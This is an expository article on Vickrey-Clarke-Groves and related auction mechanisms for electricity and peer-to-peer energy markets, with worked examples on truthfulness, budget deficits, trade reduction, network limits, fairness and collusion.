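A buyer's payment is normally negative, meaning that the buyer pays the operator. *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* starts from the classical VCG auction, in which each driver pays the welfare that the other drivers lose because she takes part. If a station has one available charger, and one driver values it at $5 and another at $3, the first gets it and pays $3. All the money in this auction goes to the station, but when buyers and sellers both report, the operator may have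 to pay out more than it collects.

### Why honesty is a dominant strategy

Agent i ends up with

uᵢ = vᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(x*) − W₋ᵢ.

The last term does not depend on agent i's report. The other two add up to total welfare, calculated from agent i's true value and the others' reports, and agent i can influence this sum only by changing x*. If agent i reports honestly, the operator chooses x* to maximise this sum, so a false report can at best lead to an equally good allocation. This holds even if the others report falsely, so a false report by A may change what B receives, but honest reporting is still optimal for B.

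The proof also works with any other term hᵢ(r₋ᵢ) in place of −W₋ᵢ, as long as agent i cannot influence it. Payments of this form are called Groves payments. Nisan notes in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that the choice of hᵢ affects the size and direction of payments, but not incentives. With hᵢ = 0, B would have to pay the operator 80 cents, the cost of the power from A and C. Reporting honestly would still be B's best choice if it participated, but B would do better not to participate.

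Clarke's choice, hᵢ = −W₋ᵢ, solves this. An honest agent's utility then equals total welfare with the agent minus total welfare without it. For a supplier this can't be negative, because the operator could always leave the supplier idle. Sessa and colleagues prove that truthfulness and voluntary participation both hold for electricity procurement with almost any grid constraints. Ma and Kumar cite a theorem by Green and Laffont that only Groves payments combine dominant-strategy truthfulness with full efficiency, so a designer who requires both can choose only hᵢ.

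### What the proof takes for granted

The proof requires x* to be the exact maximum. It also adds the others' values to agent i's own, which makes sense only if a cent is worth the same to the agent however much it already has or owes. Suppose a household values an hour of heating at 200 cents but can spend only 100. If it reports 200, it could be charged 150, which is more than it can spend. It can avoid this by reporting 100, because the charge never exceeds the value an agent reports.

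The proof also assumes that the set of possible allocations is fixed. Borokhov (2015), in *Antimonopoly Regulation Method in Energy Markets Based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves Mechanism*, points out that generators report technical limits as well as costs, and that these limits can change the set. If B understates its capacity, the proof still holds, because every schedule the operator can then choose would also have been available under a truthful report. But a plant's stated limits may also enter a shared constraint, such as the amount of reserve the system must hold. A false limit could then allow schedules that the true limit would have ruled out, and truthful reporting may no longer be the best strategy.

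The problem must also have a solution without agent i. Karaca, Sessa and colleagues (2017), in *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods*, consider this a mild condition when there are many bidders and a second market to buy from. It fails in the neighbourhood if the import connection is down, because every supplier is then pivotal. The operator could restore the condition by putting a value on unserved demand, say 100 cents per kWh. B would then receive 240 cents, A 240 and C 200, a total of 680 for power that costs 136 to produce. Under a uniform price, any one of them could push the bill to almost 1,000 cents. VCG does not eliminate the profits of market power. Borokhov observes that Clarke's version generally gives higher profits to firms with more market power, as a reward for honesty.

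Finally, the proof covers a single round of reports. Ma and Kumar explain that it does not carry over directly to agents whose circumstances change randomly over time, because a report made now also affects later allocations and payments. *Truthful Production Uncertainty in Electricity Markets* (2026) extends the payments to a two-stage market and obtains a weaker result, that each agent does best by being honest if the others are honest too.

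### Wholesale prices under VCG

Xu and Low (2015), in *An Efficient and Incentive Compatible Mechanism for Wholesale Electricity Markets*, applied VCG to generators on a network. They proved that, for any reported supply curves, VCG leads to higher prices per unit than locational marginal pricing. The difference was about 4 per cent on two standard test networks, with 14 and 30 nodes.

The condition "for any given set of reported supply curves" matters because agents report different curves under the two rules. In the neighbourhood, when everyone is honest, the households pay 260 cents under VCG and 200 under a uniform price. If the operator applied both rules to the offers that include B's 29 cents, they would pay 296 cents under VCG and 290 under a uniform price. But the relevant comparison is between VCG with honest offers and a uniform price with the offers agents make under it, and VCG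 is then cheaper, at 260 cents against 290.

Nobody can say in general which way that comparison will go. Jain (2013) shows by counterexample that strategic generators under locational prices may have no equilibrium, and that when one exists, the efficiency loss can be arbitrarily large. The 4 per cent figure is also specific to its test networks. In the neighbourhood the gap is 30 per cent, because removing one of only three suppliers forces the operator to buy expensive imports.

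Xu and Low also study a day-ahead market with start-up costs and uncertain renewable output. Honesty remains a dominant strategy for conventional generators, and none of them expects a loss. The absence of expected losses is an advantage over a uniform price, which operators have to supplement with uplift payments.

### Trading power cuts

Consumers' private information matters most when there is not enough power for everyone. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (Mahuze, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies data centres and other large customers that accept interruptions in return for a quicker grid connection. An operator that cuts everyone by the same proportion ignores how much each customer loses. A survey of the Texas market cited in the paper estimates the loss at $4,000 per MWh for homes and $667,000 per MWh for small commercial and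 industrial customers.

In the market they propose, each agent starts with an obligation to cut its consumption by a certain amount and reports what a lost MWh would cost it. The operator shifts the cuts towards agents who report lower losses, as far as the lines allow, and agents whose cuts shrink pay those whose cuts grow. Mahuze and colleagues tested the design on a network with three nodes (or buses), a standard 24-bus test network from the engineering association IEEE, and a reduced model of the New York grid. Welfare in the table is the value of the consumption that remains, in millions of dollars per shortage.

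| | 3-bus | IEEE 24-bus | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Cut, of total load (MW) | 230 of 640 | 492 of 990 | 6,815 of 15,612 |
| Welfare, equal proportions | 8.78 | 7.40 | 207.79 |
| Welfare, trading with honest reports | 13.26 | 13.58 | 293.41 |
| Largest gain from misreporting, VCG | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest gain from misreporting, uniform price | 197% | 284% | not reported |

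Trading raises welfare by a factor of 1.41 to 1.83. The size of the gain reflects the researchers' inputs. They assigned the agents losses from $500 to $50,000 per MWh and multiplied New York's demand by 1.8 to create a deep shortage. The gain is smallest in New York because the lines into Long Island limit how much of its burden other regions can take over. Without line limits, New York's factor would be 1.71.

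These welfare figures assume honest reports, so the researchers also measured what an agent could gain by lying. For each agent they held the others at the truth, tried a range of false reports, and computed

g = (best payoff found − honest payoff) / honest payoff.

Under VCG, g was zero for all nineteen agents. The theorem implies this, so the result mainly confirms that the calculation was right. Under the uniform price, an aggregator of small devices on the 3-bus network, with a true loss of $1,000 per MWh, did best by claiming 4.94 times as much. It still took on 10 MW of other agents' cuts, but at a much higher price, and its payoff almost tripled. If it had claimed slightly more than five times its true loss, the operator would have given it full service and charged it for 40 MW of relief, leaving it more than $100,000 out of pocket. To profit safely from this lie, the aggregator would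 need a good idea of what the others had reported.

The uniform price is a weak baseline in this comparison, however, because it is the same on both sides of a congested line. Mahuze and colleagues recommend locational prices for their market but did not measure how much agents could gain under them. They treat VCG only as a benchmark, because it may need a subsidy and takes many more calculations.

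### One more optimisation for each agent

*Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* accepts that VCG is perfectly efficient in theory, but argues that research has little practical value if it preserves dominant-strategy truthfulness by compromising on everything else.

Computing time is the easiest of these problems to quantify. Setting a uniform price takes one optimisation, while VCG with N agents takes N + 1. An operator that dealt directly with 10,000 homes would have to solve its scheduling problem 10,001 times. *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* (2026) describes this as the main drawback of VCG compared with prices, and adds that in complex tasks an agent would find it hard to profit from a false cost function anyway.

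The runs often take less time than one would expect from their number. A supplier that sells nothing needs no run of its own, since the schedule without it is the same. The remaining runs don't depend on each other, so separate processors can do them at the same time. Mahuze and colleagues' program found an allocation for the 24-bus network in 0.034 seconds, and at that speed all nine runs would take about a third of a second. The problem is harder when the schedule includes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to start a power plant or a washing machine. The operator may then have to accept a good schedule instead of the best one.

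### What approximate schedules do to truthfulness

Suppose the neighbourhood's operator saves time by rounding every offer up to the next 10 cents, and its software takes C before B when they tie. B's honest offer of 14 cents becomes 20, which ties with C's, so the operator takes 4 kWh from C and only 2 from B. The schedule costs 148 cents instead of 136. If the operator still uses the VCG formula, B receives 60 cents and makes a profit of 32. If B instead claims a cost of 10 cents, it is chosen before C, sells 4 kWh, receives 100 cents and makes a profit of 44.

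B's lie has improved the schedule, and B has pocketed the 12 cents that the software would have wasted. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, show that this is the general pattern. An agent's utility under the VCG formula still equals total welfare plus a term that it cannot influence, so a lie pays only if it leads the software to a better schedule. It follows that

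gain from lying ≤ welfare of the best schedule − welfare of the schedule under honesty,

with the others' reports held fixed on both sides.

This limit is less reassuring in a large market. If an hour's power costs $1 million and the software comes within 1 per cent of the lowest cost, the limit is about $10,000, even for a household whose own supply is worth a dollar. Honest households may also lose money by taking part. If the software happens to find a better solution when it leaves a household out, that household can be charged thousands of dollars under the formula.

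Shao, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement under Approximate VCG*, give a much smaller limit on what an agent can gain by lying, (1 − α)C, where α is the share of the best possible welfare that the software guarantees and C is the most that any one agent can add to welfare. This limit does not hold in general, because a small agent's lie may correct a large error in everyone else's schedule. The paper proposes to deter lies with an immediate fine of more than (1 − α)C/ρ, where ρ is the probability of detecting a false report. If detection works 60 per cent of the time, the fine must exceed the limit by more than two-thirds. Like other fines, it is of little use when agents report private preferences that the operator cannot check.

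A sounder remedy is to shorten the list of schedules and optimise exactly over those that remain. *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009) calls such algorithms maximal in range. The proof of truthfulness still applies, as long as the operator fixes the list before it sees any reports. If each supplier in the neighbourhood could only run at full output or not at all, the operator would choose A, B and 2 kWh of imports, for 156 cents. Honest reporting would again be a dominant strategy, but the schedule would cost 20 cents more than the best one. The loss can be far larger. Nisan and Ronen prove that for a broad class of cost-minimisation problems, any truthful mechanism of this type that does not fully optimise will, for some reports, give results arbitrarily far from the best.

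Nisan and Ronen therefore suggest giving agents a second chance. B would report its true 14 cents and attach an appeal, asking the software to try the schedule it would have found if B had reported 10. The operator compares both schedules at the reported costs and keeps the cheaper one. An agent that knows of a useful lie can have the operator test it, so it doesn't need to lie. Nobody had tried this when Nisan and Ronen wrote *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*. Sanghvi and Parkes (2004), in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, instead aim only to make a profitable lie very hard to compute. Nisan and Ronen object that the hardness in this kind of defence concerns the worst case, and that profitable lies may be easy to find in typical cases.

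### Personal prices

VCG pays A and B an average of 25 cents per kWh and C 30 cents. The most expensive supplier gets the best rate because C's 2 kWh replace only imports, while half of what A and B supply replaces power from C, which is cheaper than imports. C's neighbours may find this hard to accept. An operator could print the explanation on a bill, but a household could not check it without knowing everyone else's costs.

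The differences shrink in a larger market. If one B drops out of the combined market of two neighbourhoods, the two Cs replace its 4 kWh at 20 cents per kWh, so B's VCG payment is 80 cents. The same calculation gives 20 cents per kWh for every other supplier, so VCG pays them all the uniform price. Ma and Kumar prove that payments under their version of VCG similarly approach ordinary price payments as the number of agents grows.

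*Incentives for efficient price formation in markets with non convexities* (2019) reaches a related conclusion for markets with start-up costs and other indivisible decisions. With common prices and side payments, truthful bidding becomes a dominant strategy in the limit of a large market. The side payments shrink to zero as a share of total surplus, though they can still be large in absolute terms. If these results are a fair guide, an operator needs personal prices mainly where few suppliers compete, such as behind a congested line.

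VCG is used in some markets despite its complexity. Sessa and colleagues mention Facebook's advertising auctions and variants used to sell radio spectrum. But Karaca and colleagues say VCG is rarely used in practice because groups of bidders can manipulate the payments together.

### Revealing true costs

Under VCG a supplier's offer reveals its cost, whereas offers in a market that pays suppliers what they ask include a mark-up of unknown size. A customer who saw B's VCG offer would know, when negotiating a long-term contract, that B can go down to 14 cents. Borokhov reports the critics' view that the damage from revealing costs to competitors may outweigh the benefit of an honest offer. If so, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy when the agent's other business is taken into account. Keeping offers confidential helps, and so does using mechanisms that require less information.

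Borokhov's own proposal limits VCG to firms with market power and keeps the ordinary price for everyone else. For each regulated firm, the regulator estimates the honest offer and uses the estimate only to set the constant hᵢ. If the estimate is exact, an honest firm earns what it would have earned by bidding honestly at market prices. In the neighbourhood, B would receive 160 cents minus the others' costs. If B is honest, it would receive 80 cents, the same as under the uniform price, and make a profit of 24 cents. An offer of 29 cents would cut that profit to 12 cents. If the same rule also applied to C, the households would pay 200 cents, and neither supplier would gain by inflating its offer.

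Regulated firms still have to disclose their costs, but the regulator's estimates don't have to be exact. If the regulator mistakenly put B's cost at 25 cents, B would receive 90 cents instead of 80, households would pay the difference, and B would still do best by reporting honestly. The same error in a replacement offer, which many operators now impose, would have changed the schedule. Underestimating a cost causes more trouble. If the regulator put C's cost at 15 cents, C would receive 30 cents for power that costs it 40, and it would leave the market if it could.

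## Choosing between full welfare, a balanced budget and voluntary participation

VCG can run a deficit when buyers and sellers both report their own values and costs. Suppose a rooftop owner can supply 1 kWh at a cost of 12 cents and a neighbour values it at 20 cents, so the trade adds 8 cents of welfare. VCG charges the buyer 12 cents, the cost she causes the seller, and pays the seller 20 cents, the value he provides to the buyer. Both do best by reporting honestly, but the operator collects 12 cents and pays out 20, so it loses 8 cents, the full welfare gain from the trade.

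A price of 16 cents, halfway between the two reports, would balance the budget but give both sides a reason to misreport, as in Myerson's bargain.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer rule avoids this problem. They considered one seller, one buyer and one object, and assumed that:

- each side knows its own value but only the probabilities of the other's;
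- the two values are independent;
- each value can fall anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap;
- utility is value plus money.

Under these conditions, no mechanism that runs without outside money is efficient, Bayesian truthful and voluntary at once. This result is stronger than the one Ma and Kumar cite, which concerned dominant strategies. It holds even if honesty only has to be best on average, and even if "voluntary" only means that nobody who knows their own value expects to lose.

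To see why, suppose that the seller's cost and the buyer's value can each be anything from 10 to 30 cents with equal probability. A buyer who values the power at 21 cents could claim to value it at 20, and each time she got the power she would gain a cent more than a buyer who really values it at 20. A truthful mechanism must give her at least that much more. Repeating the argument in small steps up from 10 cents shows that the allocation rule fixes every buyer's average gain, apart from a constant that is the same for all buyers. The same argument applies to sellers, starting at 30 cents and moving down.

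All efficient mechanisms trade in the same cases, so their average gains can differ only by these constants. Under VCG, a buyer who values the energy at 10 cents and a seller whose cost is 30 cents never trade, so they gain nothing. A voluntary mechanism can't give them less than that, so an efficient one can't give anyone less on average than VCG does. VCG gives the buyer and the seller each the whole gain from trade, so the operator has to add an amount equal to that gain. The average gain here is 3.33 cents, so any efficient voluntary mechanism needs an average subsidy of at least 3.33 cents for each possible trade.

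The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss when there is no subsidy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a 1983 result by Chatterjee and Samuelson that strategic bidding between two parties prevents trades in which the value is only slightly above the cost. With the halfway price and the 10-to-30 range, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer with value b bids 5 + 2b/3 and a seller with cost s asks for 8.33 + 2s/3. They trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 5 cents. The rooftop owner and the neighbour still trade, at 17.33 cents, but average welfare falls by about 16 per cent, from 3.33 cents to 2.81. No mechanism without a subsidy does better on average in this case.

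The theorem doesn't cover every situation. For example, if costs always lie between 5 and 12 cents and values between 15 and 30, a fixed price of 13 cents meets every requirement. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that utility is value plus money, and shows that efficient trade is possible if people want more of the good as they get richer and their private information doesn't affect their utility too strongly. This is unlikely to help with a single kWh, which costs too little to make anyone noticeably richer or poorer. Ownership matters more. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners who start with equal shares can reassign an asset efficiently, which may be useful to neighbours who own a battery together.

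For local energy markets, the most important exception concerns market size. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many results showing that trade becomes efficient in the limit as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, so the conflict is worst in small markets.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) applies the theorem to negotiations over renovating buildings to save energy. It concludes that researchers should ask which property to relax and what would be lost by relaxing it, and an energy market designer has to answer the same question.

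### Paying the deficit

An operator can keep VCG if someone else covers the loss. A fixed charge on every grid connection would do this without affecting what anyone reports, because the charge doesn't depend on the reports. But households that never trade would then help cover the losses from a market they don't use.

If only participants cover the deficit, some of them will leave. In the 10-to-30 example, an entry fee of 1.67 cents on each side would cover the average deficit. A buyer with value b expects to gain (b − 10)²/40 cents from VCG. Buyers with values below about 18.2 cents expect to gain less than the fee, so they would stay out, even though some of their trades would have raised welfare. The fee on trades in *Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets* has a similar weakness, but the fee shrinks as the market grows.

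Some researchers consider the subsidy worth paying. In the master's thesis *Truthful Trading in Local Energy Markets*, Liu (2020) simulated communities of 50, 100 and 500 households and compared VCG with an auction that gives up some trades and leaves the operator with a profit. Liu judged VCG the better mechanism. This supports VCG on efficiency, but it doesn't establish who should pay the subsidy.

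### Balancing the budget with Bayesian payments

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found payments that are efficient and always balance. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Arrow constructed them independently. Where VCG uses the others' actual reports, these payments use an agent's average effect on the others, calculated from the probabilities of their values:

ξᵢ(rᵢ) = E[Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x(rᵢ, θ₋ᵢ))],

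tᵢ = ξᵢ(rᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ξⱼ(rⱼ)/(n − 1).

Agent i receives ξᵢ, and the other n − 1 agents each pay an equal share of it, so the payments always add up to zero. Agent i can't influence what it pays to the others. If the others are honest, its own value plus ξᵢ equals total welfare on average, and agent i maximises this sum by being honest too.

For the buyer and seller in the 10-to-30 example, the formula alone would favour the seller heavily. A fixed transfer of 10 cents to the buyer gives the two sides equal prospects and doesn't affect their incentives. The buyer then pays the seller

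10 + (b² − s²)/40 cents.

If the buyer values the energy at 20 cents and it costs the seller 12 cents to supply, the buyer pays 16.4 cents. The buyer gains 3.6 cents, the seller gains 4.4 cents, and the operator needs no subsidy.

But she owes the payment even when there is no trade. If her value is 16 cents and the seller's cost is 20, she pays 6.4 cents and gets no power. A buyer's average gain is (b − 10)²/40 − 1.67 cents, the same as under VCG with the entry fee, so buyers with values below 18.2 cents would again rather stay out. This is unavoidable, by the argument behind the theorem, because both mechanisms are efficient and truthful.

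The payments also depend on the operator and the agents having the same beliefs. Suppose the operator still assumes that costs lie between 10 and 30 cents, but the buyer sees that the sun is shining and expects costs between 10 and 20. Her best report is then 20 cents, whatever the power is worth to her. If it is worth 12 cents to her and costs the seller 15, the trade wastes 3 cents. *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) cites Aoyagi's 1998 work on balanced Bayesian payments for values that aren't independent, but those payments still depend on the operator's model of the probabilities.

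Another option is to rely on an equilibrium in which agents respond to each other. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes a scheme in which each agent proposes how to divide the whole resource among all agents and pays a penalty if the proposals are inconsistent. The only equilibrium maximises welfare and the budget balances, but no agent has a dominant strategy.

### Giving up the least valuable trade

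McAfee's double auction, published in 1992, keeps dominant-strategy truthfulness, voluntary participation and a budget without a deficit, and sacrifices a little welfare. Each buyer wants one unit and each seller has one. The operator proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the bids from the highest, b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ …, and the offers from the lowest, s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ ….
2. Find k, the largest number for which bₖ ≥ sₖ. Full welfare requires k trades.
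3. Calculate p = (bₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₁)/2, the average of the next bid and the next offer in the ranking.
4. If p lies between sₖ and bₖ, let all k pairs trade at p.
5. Otherwise, or if there is no next bid or offer, let only the first k − 1 pairs trade. Each buyer pays bₖ, each seller receives sₖ, and the operator keeps the difference.

Suppose four buyers value a kWh at 30, 25, 20 and 15 cents, and four sellers have costs of 10, 14, 18 and 28. Three trades are worthwhile, with gains of 20, 11 and 2 cents, so full welfare is 33 cents. The average of the fourth buyer's value and the fourth seller's cost is p = (15 + 28)/2 = 21.5 cents, which is more than the third buyer will pay. The operator therefore drops the third trade. The first two buyers pay 20 cents each, the first two sellers receive 18 each, and the operator keeps 4 cents. Welfare is 31 cents, 2 less than the maximum.

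| | Halfway price | VCG | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Each buyer pays (cents) | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Each seller receives (cents) | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Operator's balance (cents) | 0 | −6 | +4 |
| Welfare under honest reports (cents) | 33 | 33 | 31 |
| Honesty is a dominant strategy | no | yes | yes |

The auction is truthful because an agent that trades can't affect its own price, which depends only on the reports of agents further down the ranking. If the third buyer claimed a value of 22 cents to keep her trade, p would lie within the permitted range and all three pairs would trade, but she would pay 21.5 cents for power she values at 20. Had the fourth seller's cost been 22 cents instead of 28, p would have been 18.5, and all three pairs would have traded on honest reports, with no welfare lost and no money left over.

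The dropped trade is the least valuable of the k, so the auction loses at most 1/k of full welfare. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes the loss as at most one trade between parties who hardly care whether it happens. This is fair for a large market but not for a small one. With only the original rooftop owner and neighbour, the operator cannot calculate p and cancels their trade. If a buyer bidding 15 cents and a seller asking 28 join them, p is 21.5 cents, and the operator still cancels their trade, which is worth 8 cents.

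An operator can also choose at random between VCG and dropping a trade. In the example with four buyers, a 60 per cent chance of dropping the trade would balance the budget on average and cut the expected welfare loss from 2 cents to 1.2 cents. However, the operator has to set this probability before it sees the reports, so it can balance the budget only on average across the markets it expects.

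### Peer-to-peer auctions in simulation

Homes trade different quantities, and more power is lost the further it travels. *Incentive-compatible double auction for Peer-to-Peer energy trading* (Sim, Lee and Yoon, 2025) combines trade reduction with VCG to deal with both. The auction first finds the best matches after accounting for losses and transaction fees. It then calculates a threshold price from the least favourable bid and offer among these matches. It removes every pairing that doesn't beat the threshold or that helped to set it, and matches the rest again. The final payments resemble VCG's, but buyers never pay less than the threshold and sellers never receive more, so the operator has no deficit.

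The 1,000 simulations used Korean data, and each covered an hour with 20 buyers and 15 sellers. The table shows averages in won for the highest transaction fees tested.

| | Sim and colleagues' auction | VCG | Auction that ignores fees when matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 156.66 | 158.33 | 152.07 |
| Buyers' and sellers' gains | 145.86 | 175.38 | 130.94 |
| Operator's balance | +10.80 | −17.05 | +21.13 |

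The auction achieves 98.9 per cent of VCG's welfare without a subsidy. Ignoring fees during matching reduces welfare more than removing the deficit does. But households gain 17 per cent less than under VCG, partly because they don't receive VCG's subsidy and partly because the operator keeps a surplus. If the operator returned this surplus, it would have to do so in a way that no report could influence.

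These results assume honest reports, but the proof that honesty is a dominant strategy has a gap. It assumes that agents who remain in the market can't influence the threshold. Because the auction removes pairings rather than whole agents, an agent can influence the threshold through one pairing and still trade in another. Suppose a buyer wants 2 kWh at 20 cents each, and two sellers each have 1 kWh at a cost of 10. Trading with the second seller costs 2 cents in fees, which the two parties share. After fees, the least favourable bid is 19 cents and the least favourable offer is 11, so the threshold is 15. The auction removes the second pairing, and the buyer pays the first seller 15 cents. If she claims a value of 16 instead, the threshold falls to 13 and she saves 2 cents. Removing the whole agent would prevent this but eliminate more trades. Sim and colleagues also assume that everyone's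 quantities are public, so their auction doesn't protect against a household misreporting how much it has to sell.

Linking small markets can raise welfare more than refining the rules within each. An earlier simulation by Sim, Lee and Yoon, in *Trustful double auction design for Peer-to-Peer energy trading between interconnected micro-grids*, connected two communities, one with 35 buyers and 10 sellers and the other with 10 buyers and 35 sellers. Each community held its own auction, and a second auction matched the remaining traders. Welfare rose by 23 per cent in one community and 25 per cent in the other, even after the traders had paid for line losses and any deficit. The size of the gains reflects how unbalanced the two communities were.

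Several other recent designs don't have truthful prices. In *Real-Time Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading for Multi-Microgrids* (2025), the operator adjusts an announced price until supply meets demand, so large traders have the usual incentive to misreport under a uniform price. In Shao and colleagues' auction, only traders who misreport pay fines, so the fines may not cover VCG's deficit. Their model also allows reports within a few per cent of the truth, to avoid punishing households for faulty sensors or forecasts.

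A market without an operator balances its budget automatically, since each buyer pays a seller directly. Le Cadre, Jacquot and colleagues (2018), in *Peer-to-Peer Electricity Market Analysis*, prove that such a market can reach full welfare if the two sides of every trade put the same price on it. They consider it very unlikely that every pair will do so, and the other equilibria can be less efficient.

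### How network limits change the auction

Trade reduction loses more welfare when congestion splits a market. Suppose that in the example with four buyers, the buyers at 30 and 25 cents live on one street with the sellers at 10 and 14, and everyone else lives on another. If the cable between the streets fails, full welfare is still 33 cents, because all the worthwhile trades can take place within a street. But the operator must run two auctions, and each drops a trade, so the total loss is 13 cents instead of 2.

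Network limits can be more complicated than one full cable. *A Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading Framework in Distribution Systems Considering Network Constraints* (2023) studies overloaded lines, voltage, and the balance between the three phases, the separate live wires that supply a street. It finds that two homes on the same phase can trade more than two homes on different phases, and that the amount any pair can trade depends on the other pairs' trades. A standard double auction doesn't work under these conditions. McAfee's rule ranks buyers and sellers separately by price alone, so dropping the last trade in the ranking may not relieve any limit, or may upset a balance that another trade depends on.

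In the simulations of *Loss Allocation in Joint Transmission and Distribution Peer-to-Peer Markets* (2020), trades that ignored the grid's limits overloaded lines, especially in local networks. Including the limits changed prices across the network and lowered the average from €15.6 to €14.5 per MWh. The lower average doesn't mean that power became cheaper to produce. Extra limits can only reduce the best achievable welfare, even if some buyers pay less.

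Many designs use fees to steer trades away from network problems. *Loss-aware Pricing Strategies for Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading* (2025) adjusts network tariffs by location and reports lower costs and losses than with constant tariffs on a standard 33-node test network. *Privacy-Preserving Local Energy Trading Considering Network Fees* (2026) calculates a fee for each possible pair of households when a new household joins, to encourage neighbours to trade with each other. However, its auction sets prices by averaging, so traders near the margin can gain by misreporting, as they can with the halfway price.

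The evidence for truthful peer-to-peer auctions is therefore strongest for markets with ample network capacity. Sim and colleagues leave network limits to future work.

### Who gets the gains

A cent adds the same amount to social welfare whoever receives it. A household may report a low value because it doesn't need the power or because it has little money, and the operator can't tell which from the report.

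One remedy is to give some households more weight. Suppose two households want the same kWh, and one values it at 20 cents while a poorer one values it at 15. If the operator multiplies the poorer household's reported value by 1.5, its bid counts as 22.5 cents and it gets the power. It should pay 20/1.5 = 13.3 cents, the lowest value it could have reported and still won. Honesty remains a dominant strategy, provided that the operator bases the weights on facts the household can't misreport. Unweighted welfare is 5 cents lower than if the other household had received the power.

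Other proposals limit the price. *Social Shaping for Transactive Energy Systems* (Salehi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites the enormous bills that some Texans received in February 2021. It calls a price socially acceptable if it stays below an agreed threshold, and restricts the preferences that agents may have in the market so that the price can't exceed it. An agent whose real preferences fall outside the permitted range then can't report them honestly.

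A high price need not hurt the agents who are priced out, as an example from Salehi and colleagues shows. Three agents generate 20 units of power between them and a fourth generates none. When the amount the fourth agent would ideally consume rises from 5 units to 30, the price rises by a factor of 57, to 100 per unit, and the fourth agent buys all the power. The other three gain by selling, because no unit is worth more than 25 to any of them, although Salehi and colleagues worry that such a price could shut them out. A price limit would protect the fourth agent at the expense of the other three.

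Shomalzadeh and Monshizadeh look for the smallest change to the agents' utility functions that brings the price down to the threshold. In their case study, four prosumers share 80 kWh, and the method lowers the price from €8.26 to €4 per kWh. From their data, one can calculate how much each prosumer gains compared with not trading, using its original utility function.

| Gain from trading (euros) | Price of 8.26 | Price of 4 |
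|---|---|---|
| Prosumer 1 (seller) | 19.57 | −12.09 |
| Prosumer 2 (buyer) | 15.16 | 36.16 |
| Prosumer 3 (buyer) | 14.02 | 22.04 |
| Prosumer 4 (buyer) | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Total | 48.82 | 47.01 |

The efficiency loss is modest, at €1.82 or 3.7 per cent of the gains from trade, but participation is a bigger problem. Prosumer 1 sells more power than before at half the price, and would be €12 better off not trading. If it could choose how much to sell at a price of €4, it would sell only 2 kWh, while the others would want to buy almost 10. The method works because the model's agents take prices as given and adopt the adjusted utility functions, but a self-interested seller would have good reason to refuse.

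Most of the gain to buyers also goes to Prosumer 2, whose need is much less urgent than that of Prosumers 3 and 4. The operator could instead keep the price of €8.26, charge Prosumer 1 a fixed €10, and give the money to Prosumers 3 and 4. Everyone would still gain from trading, and no welfare would be lost. The charge can't depend on Prosumer 1's report and must stay below €19.57, which the operator could calculate only if it already knew Prosumer 1's preferences.

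## Preventing groups and false identities from exploiting the payments

VCG makes honesty the best choice for an agent acting alone, but two agents who agree on what to report can still gain. Suppose an operator needs 10 kWh, and one supplier offers an all-or-nothing block of 10 kWh for 100 cents. Two other agents can each supply 5 kWh at a true cost of 70 cents, or 140 cents in total, so the block wins if everyone is honest.

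Now suppose both losing agents report a cost of zero. The operator takes 5 kWh from each. If either were missing, the operator would have to buy the block for 100 cents, so VCG pays each 100 cents. Together they receive 200 cents for power that costs them 140, a combined profit of 60 cents.

| Cents | All honest | Only the first reports zero | Both report zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's profit | 0 | −40 | 30 |
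| Second agent's profit | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Operator pays | 140 | 130 | 200 |
| True cost of production | 100 | 140 | 140 |

If only one of the two agents reports zero, it loses money, as the proof of truthfulness requires. But once both report zero, neither can gain by returning to a truthful report, so their agreement doesn't need enforcing.

### One owner with several registrations

An owner of two 5 kWh batteries can do this without a partner. If she registers them as one agent with a cost of 140 cents, the operator chooses the block instead, but she can collect 200 cents by registering them separately and reporting a cost of zero for each. More registrations would increase her payment further. If she could register the same capacity as ten 1 kWh devices, she would collect 1,000 cents, because the operator would need the block if any one of the ten were missing.

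Economists call it shill bidding when one participant bids under several identities. Sessa and colleagues give an example in which an operator needs 800 MW of reserve capacity and the lowest offer is 40,000 Swiss francs (CHF). The owner of a plant with higher costs poses as four bidders, each offering 200 MW for nothing, and receives CHF 40,000 for each.

Aggregators are well placed to do the same, since they may register hundreds of devices. The devices are real, so checking that each one exists would not expose the scheme. If the operator knows which devices one firm controls, it can calculate a single VCG payment for all of them. The two batteries would then earn 100 cents in total, and the owner would lose 40. But ownership records may not show that the same software bids for devices in different households.

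### The core and the meaning of "coalition-proof"

The two agents replace the block only once, but VCG pays for the replacement twice. When both agents report zero, the operator pays 200 cents, although the block's owner would supply the same power for 150. Payments in the core avoid this, because under them no group that includes the operator can do better by dealing among its own members.

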